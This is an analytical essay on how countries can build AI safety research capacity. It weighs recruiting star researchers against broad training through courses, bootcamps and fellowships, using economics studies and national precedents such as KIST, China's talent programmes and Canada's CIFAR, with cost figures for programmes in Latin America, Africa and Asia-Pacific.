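The harshest of these events took place in Germany, where the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists and Allied bombers later destroyed university buildings. Some departments lost many people or much of their equipment, while others lost little. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) estimates that losing 10% of a department's human capital, meaning its scientists, cut output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its physical capital cut output by only 0.05. Only the loss from the dismissals persisted in the long run.

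According to the literature review by Agrawal and colleagues, departments that lost their stars produced less mainly because they could no longer recruit other successful scientists. In an earlier study, Waldinger found no drop in the productivity of the colleagues who remained. These findings strongly support concentration, and spending on people before buildings.

Equipment can matter more than the German results suggest. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) finds that, among scientists whose institutions had explosions, fires or floods, those who lost specialised equipment suffered a substantial and lasting fall in output. Safety researchers mostly use general-purpose chips, and a group can rent replacements within days. Privileged access to a company's closed model is much harder to replace,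 so it may be the AI equivalent of specialised equipment.

Sudden deaths of star scientists show how much they contribute to their collaborators' work. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active, at an average age of 57. It followed 5,267 pairs of stars and co-authors, and compared the co-authors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had lived. After the death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

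The co-authors seem to have lost a source of ideas. Those whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost 12.2%. Co-authors of the most cited stars lost more than others, but co-authors of the best-funded stars did not, and the star's links to grant-making bodies made no clear difference.

Azoulay and colleagues found that when a star researcher died, people at the same institution lost no more than people elsewhere. This weakens the case for a national institute, because the benefit of a star seems to come from shared topics rather than a shared workplace. A country might get much of that benefit by paying for its researchers to collaborate with someone in London. But as the study points out, an institution may compensate its staff after a death, which would hide a local loss. The study also covered faculty members, who had already learned how to do research, and a beginner probably gains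 more from having a supervisor nearby.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a later study by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, is the best evidence against concentration. It compares activity in the small subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 with activity in matched subfields whose star had survived. After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%.

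Outsiders wrote most of the papers in these subfields, so the rise in their output outweighed the fall in collaborators' output. Of every 100 papers before the death, collaborators wrote about 11 and outsiders about 89. Applying the two percentage changes gives about 9 and 97, a total of 105 or 106. The direct estimate was an overall rise of 5.2%, but it was too imprecise to rule out no change.

The newcomers came mainly from other fields, drew on different literature and were especially likely to write highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over funding or journals to keep them out. Outsiders seem to have been unwilling to challenge a star in the star's own field. But fewer outsiders entered after a star's death when the star's close collaborators still controlled funding or publication.

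Both studies cover American biomedicine, where hundreds of thousands of researchers work in small, established subfields. A country with no AI safety research has no outsiders waiting to enter the field, and a star there is more likely to bring people in than to keep them out. That could change a decade later, when the first professor's former students run the field.

Agrawal and colleagues studied what happens when a department hires a star, which is what a ministry has in mind. Using 149,947 articles from 140 evolutionary biology departments between 1980 and 2008, they compared departments that recruited a star with those that had not, before and after the hire. Output per scientist rose by 46% after the star arrived, and the average quality of later hires rose by 64%. Existing scientists became no more productive overall, because those working on related topics gained and those on unrelated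 topics lost.

Their model explains how both can happen. A scientist's output depends on the knowledge of nearby colleagues. If a star adds a share *s* to the department's stock of knowledge on a topic, the output of a colleague in the same area rises by roughly *s* × *e*, where *e* is the percentage gain in output from 1% more knowledge. If *e* is 0.2, a star who adds 25% to a small department's stock raises that colleague's output by about 5%. The same person might add only 2% to a large department's stock, which would raise it by 0.4%. For colleagues in other areas, *e* is smaller. They may also lose out in hiring, because the department has a fixed number of posts and the star attracts better applicants in the star's own subject.

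The gain from better recruits was largest at institutions outside the top rank, which should encourage most of the countries considering this strategy. But Agrawal and colleagues are cautious about cause and effect. A department might hire a star because it has just received a large gift, and the gift might also explain the other gains. Their additional tests were consistent with the star causing those gains but could not prove it.

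They also suspect that most of the gain is zero-sum, because the good recruits would otherwise have gone to another department. A national funder's country still gains if the recruits would have gone to Berkeley, but not if they would have gone to another university in the same city. The list of supervisors from the stocktake helps to tell these cases apart.

### South Korea: well-paid emigrants in a new institute

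South Korea built its modern research system around returning emigrants. In May 1965 President Lyndon Johnson offered President Park Chung-hee American aid for an institute of applied science. According to Kim (2018), in *The Political Power-Mediated Expansion of Science and Technology*, the offer was in exchange for Korean troops in Vietnam and normal relations with Japan. The Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) opened in 1966, modelled on the Battelle Memorial Institute, an American contract research organisation.

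Battelle and Donald Hornig, President Johnson's science adviser, helped KIST draw up a list of Korean scientists and engineers around the world and urged them to apply, according to Financial News (2026). Moon's *The Creation of Government-supported Research Institutes during the Park Chung-hee Era* reports that KIST paid three times what national universities paid their faculty. In a separate interview with Financial News (2026), a representative of the institute said that early recruits also received apartments but still could not have been as well off as they were abroad. KIST had to pay far more than the local rate, but it did not have to match American pay.

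KIST's legal form was as important as the pay. Researchers at the older atomic energy institute were civil servants, with government salaries and strict accounting rules. KIST was an independent foundation, so it could set its own salaries and spend money more freely. Of the first 25 scientists who came from overseas, 24 renewed their contracts, and the other left to represent Korea on an international project.

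Many of KIST's people went on to lead other institutions. Its first director, Choi Hyung-sup, became science minister in 1971 and held the post for more than seven years. Its research director took over the atomic energy institute, and other staff moved to a new defence research agency. Later government institutes copied KIST's legal form.

KIST had hoped to fund itself through industry contracts, but Korean companies had little interest in research, and the government paid about half the budget, some $51 million between 1967 and 1980. Professors complained about the institute's privileges, and as they grew more critical, Park shifted some of his support from the universities to the new institutes. He had been KIST's personal patron and had donated a million won of his own money. Moon writes that the government institutes had a difficult time under the next government. *Reverse brain drain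 in South Korea* (Yoon, 1992) listed research autonomy and equality among the issues the return programme still had to address.

KIST's early success owed a lot to a military-backed president who treated the institute as his own project. An AI safety institute today could copy KIST's list of names, pay and legal independence, but it could not easily get that kind of political support.

### China: young scientists who wanted their own laboratories

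China recruited many more people, and at an earlier stage of their careers. Its Young Thousand Talents programme, which began in 2010, offered scientists under 40 a tax-free payment of 500,000 yuan (about £60,000) and a start-up grant of 1 to 3 million yuan, according to Times Higher Education's *China's Young Thousand Talents fails to attract 'top' scientists* (2023). Very few non-Chinese scientists took part, according to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*, so in practice it was a programme for Chinese emigrants.

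In a 2023 *Science* paper, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang compared 339 people who accepted offers in the first four rounds of China's Young Thousand Talents programme with 73 who declined. Those who declined had published more, at 2.93 papers a year against 2.39. They were also more likely to hold faculty posts abroad (89% against 14%) and had larger research grants, averaging about $30,000 a year against about $4,400, according to *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy.

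The recruits were still very good. HKU (2023), Wang's university, reported that they ranked in about the top 15% of young, active researchers in the United States. Most were postdoctoral researchers who could run a laboratory but lacked the money.

Shi and colleagues then matched each recruit with a scientist who had a similar doctorate and early record but stayed abroad. After returning, the recruits published 27% more papers than these peers and 2.4 times as many papers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory in the sciences. Once Shi and colleagues accounted for funding and team size, the last-author ratio fell to 1.4 and the gap in total papers almost vanished.

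So the programme seems to have worked mainly by giving capable people a team and a budget several years earlier than they would have got them in America. Even with the matching, those who chose to return may have been the most eager to run a laboratory. Some found it hard to settle back into Chinese universities, and their output slowed.

An AI safety funder could use the same approach with emigrants who are finishing a doctorate or fellowship in London or Berkeley and have ideas but no budget. A title and a salary would probably not be enough, though, because most of the Chinese gain came with students and grants.

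Returning scientists also seem to help those who never left. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises a study by Shihang Ru and colleagues of more than 600,000 papers in elite journals. The citation-based quality of a local scientist's work rose by about 8% in the year of a first joint paper with a returnee, and by about 15% three years later. The researchers chose local scientists who already had foreign co-authors, so that the gain would not simply reflect a first international contact. At a typical institution, one extra returnee was associated with a 17% gain even among scientists who had never worked with one, although an improving university may also attract more returnees. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics and were weak or absent in the life sciences.

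### Singapore: foreign stars and bonded students

Singapore hired famous foreign scientists. In 2000 the government chose biomedicine as a new pillar of the economy, and in 2003 it opened a research campus called Biopolis. Philip Yeo, who ran the state research agency A*STAR, called the senior scientists he recruited "whales" and the young Singaporeans he sent abroad for doctorates "guppies".

The whales included Edison Liu, who came from the US National Cancer Institute to set up the Genome Institute of Singapore, and David Lane, a British co-discoverer of the tumour-suppressing protein p53. Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, a married couple and leading mouse geneticists, followed in 2006. Singapore offered them well-equipped laboratories and steady funding, so they did not have to spend months each year applying for grants.

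Prominent researchers who move for better conditions can move again. Around 2010 the government began to tie more of its research funding to work with industry, which weakened the offer that had attracted Copeland, Jenkins and Liu. Copeland and Jenkins moved to Houston in 2011, and Liu soon left to run the Jackson Laboratory in the United States.

The guppies were the safeguard because they had signed bonds that obliged them to work in Singapore for several years in return for their doctorates. The foreigners gave them laboratories worth returning to, which in turn gained staff who had reasons to stay. Singapore was paying for both concentration and training, so its record is weak evidence for concentration alone. It also had far more money than most countries could put into AI safety, and a pharmaceutical industry that could employ the graduates.

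### Canada: a network first, institutes later

Canada's investment in AI started with a small programme on neural networks, led by Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. CIFAR, a Canadian organisation that pays scientists at different institutions to work together, backed the programme in 2004, when most AI researchers thought neural networks had little future. CIFAR supported a network of researchers and its meetings rather than building an institute. The members included Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York.

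In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used a neural network to win an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought their small company the next year. Canada had helped produce the breakthrough, but both students left for the United States, and Hinton began to divide his time between Google and the university.

Canada's federal government responded in 2017 with a C$125 million national AI strategy, run by CIFAR. It supported three institutes, Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton, and paid for research chairs to attract and retain professors. The professors generally kept their university posts, so they continued to supervise doctoral students. By ETO's count, Canadian safety articles are now as likely to be highly cited as American ones.

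Hinton's programme is weak evidence that a country should back a few brilliant people and wait, though people often cite it as proof. It is famous because it worked, and people forget similar bets that failed. The safer lesson is to fund people before institutes. Canada spent modestly on people for 13 years, and built institutes once it had strong groups to put in them. The programme's network also fits Azoulay and colleagues' finding that co-authors benefited from a star's ideas wherever they worked.

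### New centres in Montreal and Singapore

Two recent AI safety centres have grown from these earlier investments. In June 2025 Bengio started LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million from philanthropic donors. He is the clearest example of a local scientist who converted to AI safety, having spent three decades at the University of Montreal and founded Mila before he turned publicly to the dangers of AI in 2023. LawZero therefore started with a leading scientist already in Montreal and a pool of students and machine learning researchers around him.

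LawZero is also betting on one idea, a system it calls Scientist AI that would reason about the world and answer questions without having goals of its own. At a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, LawZero's Iulian Serban argued that current models are dangerous because they pursue goals, and that patching them won't make them safe. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Serban said the design rests on an unproven assumption, that intelligence can be separated from the drive to act. He also reported that the system had become more honest as it became more capable. A committee choosing low-risk projects might never have funded this work, which is one of the better arguments for letting a senior researcher choose the direction. But if the assumption is wrong, most of the centre's work will lose its purpose at once.

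Singapore attracted an organisation, the Berkeley group FAR.AI, rather than an individual. Ajay notes that FAR.AI's office there opened in July 2026, the same month Singapore published its updated research agenda, and calls this a major win for the country, "causal or not".

An established organisation brings methods and contacts that a new institute would need years to build. FAR.AI's workshop in Seoul drew nearly 200 people from leading AI companies, universities and governments. FAR.AI also has long experience of attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, told the workshop that his testers now rarely break through all the safeguards on the best closed models. But they often get past every layer except one, so a single new technique could defeat the whole system. A local group would find it hard to acquire that kind of experience from published papers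 alone.

The office is too new to judge. Its main weakness as an anchor is that people in California can close it. A host government that helps fund such an office could ask that local staff have authority to choose projects and that the office supervise doctoral students jointly with a local university. If the office closed, the students and some of the staff would remain.

### How concentration goes wrong

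Some prominent researchers lend a centre their name but spend little time there. China's older Thousand Talents Plan often allowed or encouraged recruits to keep their posts in the United States, which led to investigations by the American justice department, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). The Young programme required full-time work in China. An early sign of trouble is a director who attends the opening and afterwards appears mostly on video calls. A funder can count the weeks the director spends in the country and ask students when they last discussed an experiment with their supervisor. A part-time star can still be a useful collaborator for experienced researchers, but shouldn't be the only supervisor of people who are still learning to do research.

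A centre can also do excellent work for ten years and produce nobody able to take it over. If the founder is still the last author on every paper after three or four years, nobody else is learning to lead. Other warning signs are that no second person has won a grant or taken on a doctoral student. Leading researchers can leave even when they are treated well. South Korea gave its most eminent scientists the title of National Scholar, and the first two to receive it have since joined Chinese universities, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Complacency in Korea is leading to a brain drain to China* (2025). Funders should reserve posts for the second generation in the first budget, when a leading researcher's arrival makes it easy to ask for money.

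A new institute may cut itself off from the universities, as KIST partly did, and then depend on them for recruits while their professors resent its salaries. The usual remedy is to share doctoral students and make joint appointments, and an institute that has neither in its second year is showing a warning sign. Another warning sign is a staff drawn mostly from nearby departments, because the institute is then moving the country's capacity around without adding to it. Korea responded in 1971 by creating a separate graduate school of science, against the wishes of the education ministry. The school supplied trained people but also became another privileged rival to the universities.

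The least visible failure is that one person's preferences become the country's research agenda. In a small country, the leading researcher will probably advise the ministry, sit on the grant committee and examine most of the theses. Even if nobody behaves badly, others can conclude that their own ideas have no chance, as outsiders apparently did in the biomedical subfields. Funders can watch for a fall in applications from people who never worked with the leading researcher, or for a list of funded projects that all use the same method. They can also keep some of the money outside that researcher's control and ask reviewers from abroad to award it.

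## Broad training: courses, fellowships and small groups

In broad training, organisers spend a little on each beginner and more on those who continue, so a funder doesn't have to decide at the start which researcher will shape the country's agenda. The strategy assumes that the ability to do research is common, even in countries that produce little research, and that nobody can reliably tell who has it before they have tried.

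### Talent that countries leave unused

The best evidence that research ability goes to waste comes from mathematics. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, recording who later earned a doctorate in mathematics, how much each person published and how often their work was cited. Contestants from every country attempt the same six problems for up to 42 points, so their scores can be compared across countries more reliably than school marks.

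Contestants from low-income countries scored slightly higher than those from rich ones. But among people with the same score, those from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics and about half as likely to earn one from a top-ten department. The 34% and 56% figures are differences in logarithms read as percentages, which exaggerates large gaps, and an exact conversion of the first gives about 29% fewer papers.

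The gap in papers was 19% for lower middle-income countries and 8% for upper middle-income ones. Weighted by each group's share of the contestants, the gaps add up to about 10% (0.11 × 34% + 0.23 × 19% + 0.18 × 8%). That is Agarwal and Gaule's estimate of how much more the contestants would have published if all of them had published at the same rate as those from rich countries.

They could not identify the cause. Universities in poorer countries are often weaker, and a graduate whose family needs money may take a better-paid job outside science. Some contestants may have entered mainly to win a university place, or trained so hard that their scores overstated their ability. Medallists from poorer countries were no more likely to have jobs in other academic fields or visible posts in industry, so they don't seem to have moved into other equally visible careers. The cause matters to anyone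 planning a course, because teaching can help a graduate of a weak university but can't replace the salary that a graduate's family needs.

The same study suggests that some researchers can be spotted early. Each extra point at the Olympiad was associated with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate and 4.3% more citations. Gold medallists were about fifty times as likely as graduates of top-ten doctoral programmes to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. These results give a country some reason to find its medallists and back them, but only 22% of contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and about 1% were ever invited to speak at the subject's main international congress. AI safety has no Olympiad, and its researchers need to choose good questions and run careful experiments, which a timed exam doesn't measure. A test can narrow the field, but organisers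 still have to teach many people to find a few strong researchers.

### The usual sequence and what it costs

The programmes in this field form a rough sequence: reading group, introductory course, coding bootcamp, supervised project, fellowship, job. Each step usually costs more per person and has fewer places than the one before. People can skip steps, and a doctoral student in machine learning, for example, may need only the supervised project.

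A reading group needs a room, papers and someone who comes to every meeting. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) holds one every other Thursday, where members present a paper and record the talk for others. Its introductory course lasts 13 weeks, according to BAISH's *Our Programs*. Students read at home, discuss the reading each Friday and finish with a small project.

Organisers rarely have to write a course themselves. BlueDot Impact, a London organisation that runs online courses on AI safety, also helps volunteers teach its material in person. Organisers in Buenos Aires have received $15,000 in BlueDot grants and run eight groups with its material, according to *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, a fundraising appeal on Manifund. That probably comes to a few hundred dollars per student. Universities could teach such courses too, but few do. *Beyond Prompting*, by Tan,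 Kamioka and Nguyen, found strong government interest in AI safety in Japan but relatively few courses that teach students both how to use AI and how to test its safety systematically.

Hackathons, in which teams produce a short piece of research in a weekend, are a cheap way to find out who enjoys the work. In June 2026 Apart Research, which organises such events around the world, ran one with 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and Asia. *Running the Bogotá Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* describes one site, where 33 of 179 applicants came and 25 submitted a report, most of whom had never done safety research. They won 4 of the 13 awards and honourable mentions among 216 entries. The organiser thinks Bogotá was the only site with expert mentors available all weekend, which may partly explain its results, though its applicants may also have been stronger.

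The Bogotá event cost $104 per person, not counting the time of an organiser who worked unpaid on nights and weekends for six weeks. If that work amounted to a half-time job, paid at the rate of $3,000 a month that Buenos Aires budgets for a full-time organiser, the cost was about $170 per person. The Mexican sites cost only about $35 per person because universities and a state government lent the venues. AI Safety México registered 106 people there, and 65 came. Many arrived expecting to build a product, and mentors spent part of the first day explaining how a research question differs from a product. Apart chose one of the 19 projects for its fellowship.

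Coding bootcamps teach people to build and test models. Many use the curriculum of ARENA, a London programme that covers neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and evaluations in five full-time weeks. ARENA received 571 applications for its mid-2026 round, which 27 people started and 26 finished. Participants rated their skill in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. They estimated that learning the material on their own would have taken nearly ten weeks.

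Six of the 26 participants had full-time safety jobs to go to when the course ended, but all six had secured them before it began. Eight were already working in the field or on a safety fellowship when they arrived, and twelve had doctorates or were studying for them. A high success rate can therefore reflect whom a programme admits more than what it teaches. A new bootcamp in a country without such applicants should expect a lower rate, even if its teaching is just as good.

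Some formats are cheaper. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), in the Asia-Pacific region, teaches much of the ARENA curriculum on Saturdays, so participants can keep their jobs. It covers only the core topics because the full curriculum would have taken 25 Saturdays. Its first round, in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025, lasted 14 weeks, and 19 of 21 participants finished, according to *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*. The round cost A$899 (roughly US$600) per participant, excluding the organisers' pay. In Finland, 12 people followed the ARENA curriculum online for five weeks and met for a sixth to do research, as described in *Lessons from Organizing a Technical AI Safety Bootcamp*.

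After a bootcamp, participants need a research question and someone to criticise their attempts to answer it. Programmes such as SPAR match them online with a mentor for a few months of part-time work. BAISH prepares people with a weekly workshop where they reproduce recent safety papers in code, an exercise whose results everyone can check. Supervised projects mainly require mentors' time, which mentors often give free.

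Fellowships are much more expensive because they pay people to do research. AISAR, the scholarship linked to BAISH, pays advanced students $600 a month for six months of work at 20 hours a week, plus a computing budget. The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town lasted three months and offered $3,000 a month plus accommodation, according to the University of Cape Town AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025). If its fellows worked 40 hours a week, each scheme paid for about 520 hours of research per person, with stipends totalling $3,600 in Buenos Aires and $9,000 in Cape Town. AISAR is cheaper because its scholars already live in Buenos Aires and are mostly still studying.

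A place in Cape Town cost about $20,500 in full, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Stipends made up 46% of this, accommodation 10% and the salaries of research managers, who keep projects on schedule, 9%. Computing made up only 2%, or about $400, and the budget had no line for the mentors.

| Step | Programme | Cost per person | Numbers at each point |
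|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon | Bogotá, one weekend | $104 | 179 applied, 33 came, 25 submitted a report |
| Hackathon | Mérida and Guadalajara, one weekend | about $35 | 106 registered, 65 came, 1 of 19 projects led to a fellowship |
| Camp | Condor Camp in South Africa, one week | $2,542 | 24 came, 8 applied for entry-level positions, 2 reached the later stages |
| Bootcamp | TARA in Sydney and Melbourne, 14 Saturdays | A$899 | 21 started, 19 finished |
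| Bootcamp | ARENA in London, five weeks | – | 571 applied, 27 started, 26 finished |
| Fellowship | AISAR in Buenos Aires, six months part-time | $3,600 plus computing | 6 scholars in the first round, 15 places in the second |
| Fellowship | Cooperative AI in Cape Town, three months | about $20,500 | over 1,000 applied, 10 took part |

The costs don't all include the same things. The hackathon and TARA figures exclude organisers' pay, and the AISAR figure covers only the stipend.

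Broad training is cheap per student but may not be cheap per researcher. In a hypothetical programme, 100 people take an introductory course at $200 each, 20 of them go on to a Saturday bootcamp at $600 each, and three win fellowships of $20,500 each. The courses cost $20,000, the bootcamp $12,000 and the fellowships $61,500, for a total of $93,500, so about two-thirds of the budget goes to three people. If only one of the three becomes a researcher, the programme has spent $93,500 to train one researcher, excluding the organisers' pay and the researcher's salary.

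### What programmes outside the main centres have produced

Buenos Aires probably has the largest AI safety community in Latin America. BAISH, which started there in 2024, has more than 250 people in its online group, and over 80 have taken its courses. By the organisers' count, five members, including directors, have moved into full-time safety jobs, and 20 have won places on outside courses and fellowships. BAISH presents its activities as a progression from a first course through research sprints to the scholarship. Members have published on whether a model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour, and on making models debate each other so that people can judge their answers. Some of these papers have co-authors at established groups abroad.

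Most of that work came out of hackathons and workshops, and nobody in the city employs the people who did it to continue. According to a 2026 Brazilian survey, no Latin American university had a laboratory devoted to technical alignment. A paper written in a weekend can show that its author has talent, but unless someone funds the months between papers, the next one has to start from scratch.

Cape Town's fellowship attracted more experienced applicants. Ten fellows from eight countries, including South Africa, Sudan, Brazil and China, finished in April 2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Two built a tool to test whether AI agents could represent people's views faithfully in a group discussion. Another wrote a test of whether agents share private information only when appropriate. These are respectable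 results for three months. But a fellowship open to applicants worldwide builds less capacity in South Africa than its location suggests, since some of the fellows presumably went home.

AI Safety South Africa, which ran the fellowship, has also taught two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. During the fellowship, it held a research workshop at Stellenbosch University with the university's Policy Innovation Lab, which works on AI governance. Cape Town also has an advantage over London because it can receive researchers who would struggle to get a British or American visa.

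In Kenya, ILINA combines study with research positions for Africans. It works mostly on governance and law, though Sienka Dounia does technical alignment research there. A similar programme may suit a country with good law schools and few machine learning groups, as long as the programme's funders don't expect it to supply experimental researchers.

TARA has spread fastest. It accepted about 75 people in six cities for early 2026, including Manila, Singapore and Tokyo, so the ARENA curriculum reached Japan without anyone building a Japanese version of ARENA. Two years earlier, ALIGN, a Japanese alignment network, thought that very few people in the country were seriously interested in the subject, and MATS had no Japanese scholars. For TARA's next round, the organisers listed 12 possible cities, from Auckland to Delhi, and planned to choose those with the most and strongest applicants. According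 to *Zac Broeren's Quick Takes*, 95% of earlier participants were very or extremely satisfied. This is an encouraging sign about the teaching, but TARA is too new for anyone to know how many of them will do research.

One remote teaching assistant served both cities in TARA's first round, which is the main reason the model can expand so quickly. Participants in each city worked in pairs and changed partners every week. A country could copy this with a room, a dozen motivated people and a foreign assistant in a compatible time zone. In June 2025, Singapore hosted a more intensive version, a four-week camp for 12 people taught partly by graduates of ARENA and MATS. Manifund's *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (STARA)* describes the intended participants as more local and more junior than ARENA's, including people who might want jobs at Singapore AISI.

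ML4Good runs free bootcamps of about ten days, which started in France and have since reached several other countries. They are short enough for a student to attend during a holiday. BAISH's members have taken eight places on ML4Good, more than on any other outside programme, compared with four each on SPAR and a similar mentoring scheme. ML4Good therefore serves mainly to introduce people to the field and send them on to longer programmes, often abroad.

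### Why Condor Camp and the Mexican fellowship ended

Two of the best-known programmes in Latin America have closed. Condor Camp brought Brazilian university students together for about a week of talks, exercises and career advice. The AI Futures Fellowship took place at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. In its 2024 round, participants had eight weeks to work on a project with a mentor while foreign AI researchers visited the city.

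Condor Camp's record is unusually detailed. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa*, 4% of its alumni were in AI safety positions, 23% had done some safety research and 25% were organising local groups. The 4% includes someone on SPAR, a part-time mentoring scheme, so fewer had regular jobs in the field. In the latest Brazilian camp, 82% thought they would have been unlikely to get similar results without it, but people aren't the best judges of that just after enjoying a free week with new friends.

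Condor also held a camp in South Africa in November 2024, which cost $61,004 for 24 students, or $2,542 each. If 4% of those students end up in safety positions, as in Brazil, the camp will have cost about $63,500 per position. Some participants started the first AI safety groups at two South African universities. But the number worried about funding for a career in the field rose from 5 to 10 during the camp, presumably because they learned how few paid jobs there were.

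The Brazilian survey suggests that these programmes ended because there was enough local interest to start them, but few senior people and no permanent institutions to take them over. This is plausible, though it is an outsider's judgement. A lack of money alone doesn't explain Condor's case, because Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, recommended grants of $301,197 and $652,465 for the camp. Condor also depended on a small team, and one of its organisers left for other projects before the South African camp. South African organisers took on more of the work, and the country's own safety group was still active in 2026, when it ran a fellowship.

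The Mexican fellowship relied on visitors, who were excellent company for two months but went home each spring. An organiser planning something similar could ask the host university for one permanent research post before the first visitors arrive, while the programme's novelty still gives the organiser some bargaining power.

### Larger precedents in Brazil and Africa

Brazil had already tried mass training in science through Science without Borders, which President Dilma Rousseff's government launched in 2011 to send about 100,000 Brazilians abroad to study science and engineering. By early 2016 it had awarded around 93,000 scholarships, nearly four in five of them to undergraduates going for about a year. The program cost roughly 13 billion reais, or about 140,000 per scholar.

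Language was an early problem. So many students chose Portugal that the government removed it from the list of destinations in 2013, and it had to pay for language lessons for many who went elsewhere. The cost became hard to defend in a recession. The education ministry calculated that supporting about 35,000 scholars in 2015 had cost as much as school meals for 39 million children, and the ministry ended the undergraduate scholarships.

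The programme paid for the most expensive step, a year abroad, near the beginning of the sequence, before anyone had seen the students do research. They then returned to universities with no extra supervisors or posts. The government had also set its target as a number of scholarships awarded, which officials could meet without producing any researchers. The results are hard to judge because applicants needed good exam scores, so a simple comparison with students who stayed at home would partly measure how strong the scholars already were.

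African organisers of machine learning courses started with less money and brought the teachers to the students. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, founded in Cape Town in 2003 by the physicist Neil Turok, offers a residential one-year master's degree with a scholarship. Lecturers from universities around the world each teach for about three weeks, and tutors live on site all year. The institute opened centres in several other African countries, and in 2018 it started a master's degree in machine intelligence in Kigali with money from Google and Facebook. Visiting lecturers make it possible to teach without local professors, but they can't supervise a doctorate, so graduates who want one have to find a supervisor elsewhere.

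The Deep Learning Indaba, a week-long summer school, first met in Johannesburg in 2017 and has since moved from country to country. Volunteers run smaller versions, called IndabaX, in their own countries. In 2019 people from this network started Masakhane, a volunteer project to build translation systems for African languages. The organisers wrote a program that newcomers could run on free online computers after adding text in their own language. By 2020 the volunteers had published baseline results for more than 30 languages, and some contributors had no formal training in the subject.

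Masakhane is the most useful precedent for a safety organiser with many students and no supervisors. A shared question and shared code replaced some of the supervision, because beginners could compare results. The subject also suited them, because Yoruba speakers can see errors in a Yoruba translation that a professor in London can't. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests in local languages have the same advantages. Masakhane began only after two years of Indaba summer schools, though, so a funder who judged the Indaba on its first year would have seen only a successful event.

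### Too few supervisors and no lasting centre

Courses can expand faster than fellowships. Someone who finishes an introductory course can often lead a discussion group the next year, but someone who finishes a fellowship normally needs several more years before they can supervise research. If each mentor has time for five fellows, 150 fellows need 30 mentors, and people with enough experience to mentor are scarce even in London.

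The Cape Town programme relied on mentors from abroad. The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight, at places such as Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto, and none is at an African institution. The research managers were partly local, and one was a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town. Funders could treat the research manager role as a training post, because a manager who sees ten projects through learns where experiments go wrong and how experts respond, which is much of what a future supervisor needs to know. But if the foreign mentors lose interest, the local staff can't yet replace them.

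Fellowships also have trouble keeping people in a city. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship on global catastrophic risks, moved its programme from Switzerland to London. It wanted fellows to mix with the many researchers at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office, and found Switzerland's network small by comparison. Access to mentors mattered less because most would meet their fellows online anyway. Pivotal's staff also thought fellowships alone were a poor way to build a new centre, since they run for only part of the year and can do little to keep people afterwards.

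ARENA's participants give some support to the first of these reasons. They rated the value of working in the same London office at 9.4 out of 10, and many said they learned most about the field over shared meals. Pivotal moved its fellowship to serve its fellows, but the same choice may not suit a Swiss funder, which also cares about what remains in the country. Pivotal kept its organisation in Switzerland and was considering other projects outside the main centres.

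The organiser of a Lisbon safety group has proposed paying experienced founders to spend three to six months in cities without a centre, such as Seoul or Jakarta, helping a local person set up a group. The local person would own the project from the beginning and receive a salary, while the founder would provide a tested plan and keep advising from abroad. The Singapore AI Safety Hub began in a similar way, with a founder from outside the country and a local partner. A critic replied that starting a group depends on local contacts and that remote advice could supply the rest.

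The critic is probably right about most large cities, where someone already knows the universities. In Bogotá the scarce resource was an organiser's time. BAISH has the same problem, because its 16 volunteers can each spare only a few hours and its grants can't cover salaries. Paying a local organiser for a year may therefore achieve more than bringing in a visiting founder, unless nobody in the city has run anything comparable.

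### Starting small, and what has changed since 2023

In June 2023 a Brazilian who had helped run Condor Camp published advice for organisers in low- and middle-income countries. The previous winter, the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to AI safety, had frozen or slowed many of their projects. Some professors in Brazil, India and Mexico were warning students that the field resembled a doomsday cult. Then ChatGPT and a widely reported open letter made the subject respectable, and newcomers began planning think tanks and meetings with ministers.

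He advised them to start with something modest, such as teaching a small group of colleagues, and to ask experienced people for criticism early. He thought only organisers with a good record should approach politicians, because an amateurish first meeting could persuade officials to listen to other lobbyists instead. He also worried that training might backfire, because he knew of people who had left poorer countries for safety fellowships and ended up helping companies make AI more capable. And the most talented students might have found opportunities abroad without any help, in which case the programme would have added little.

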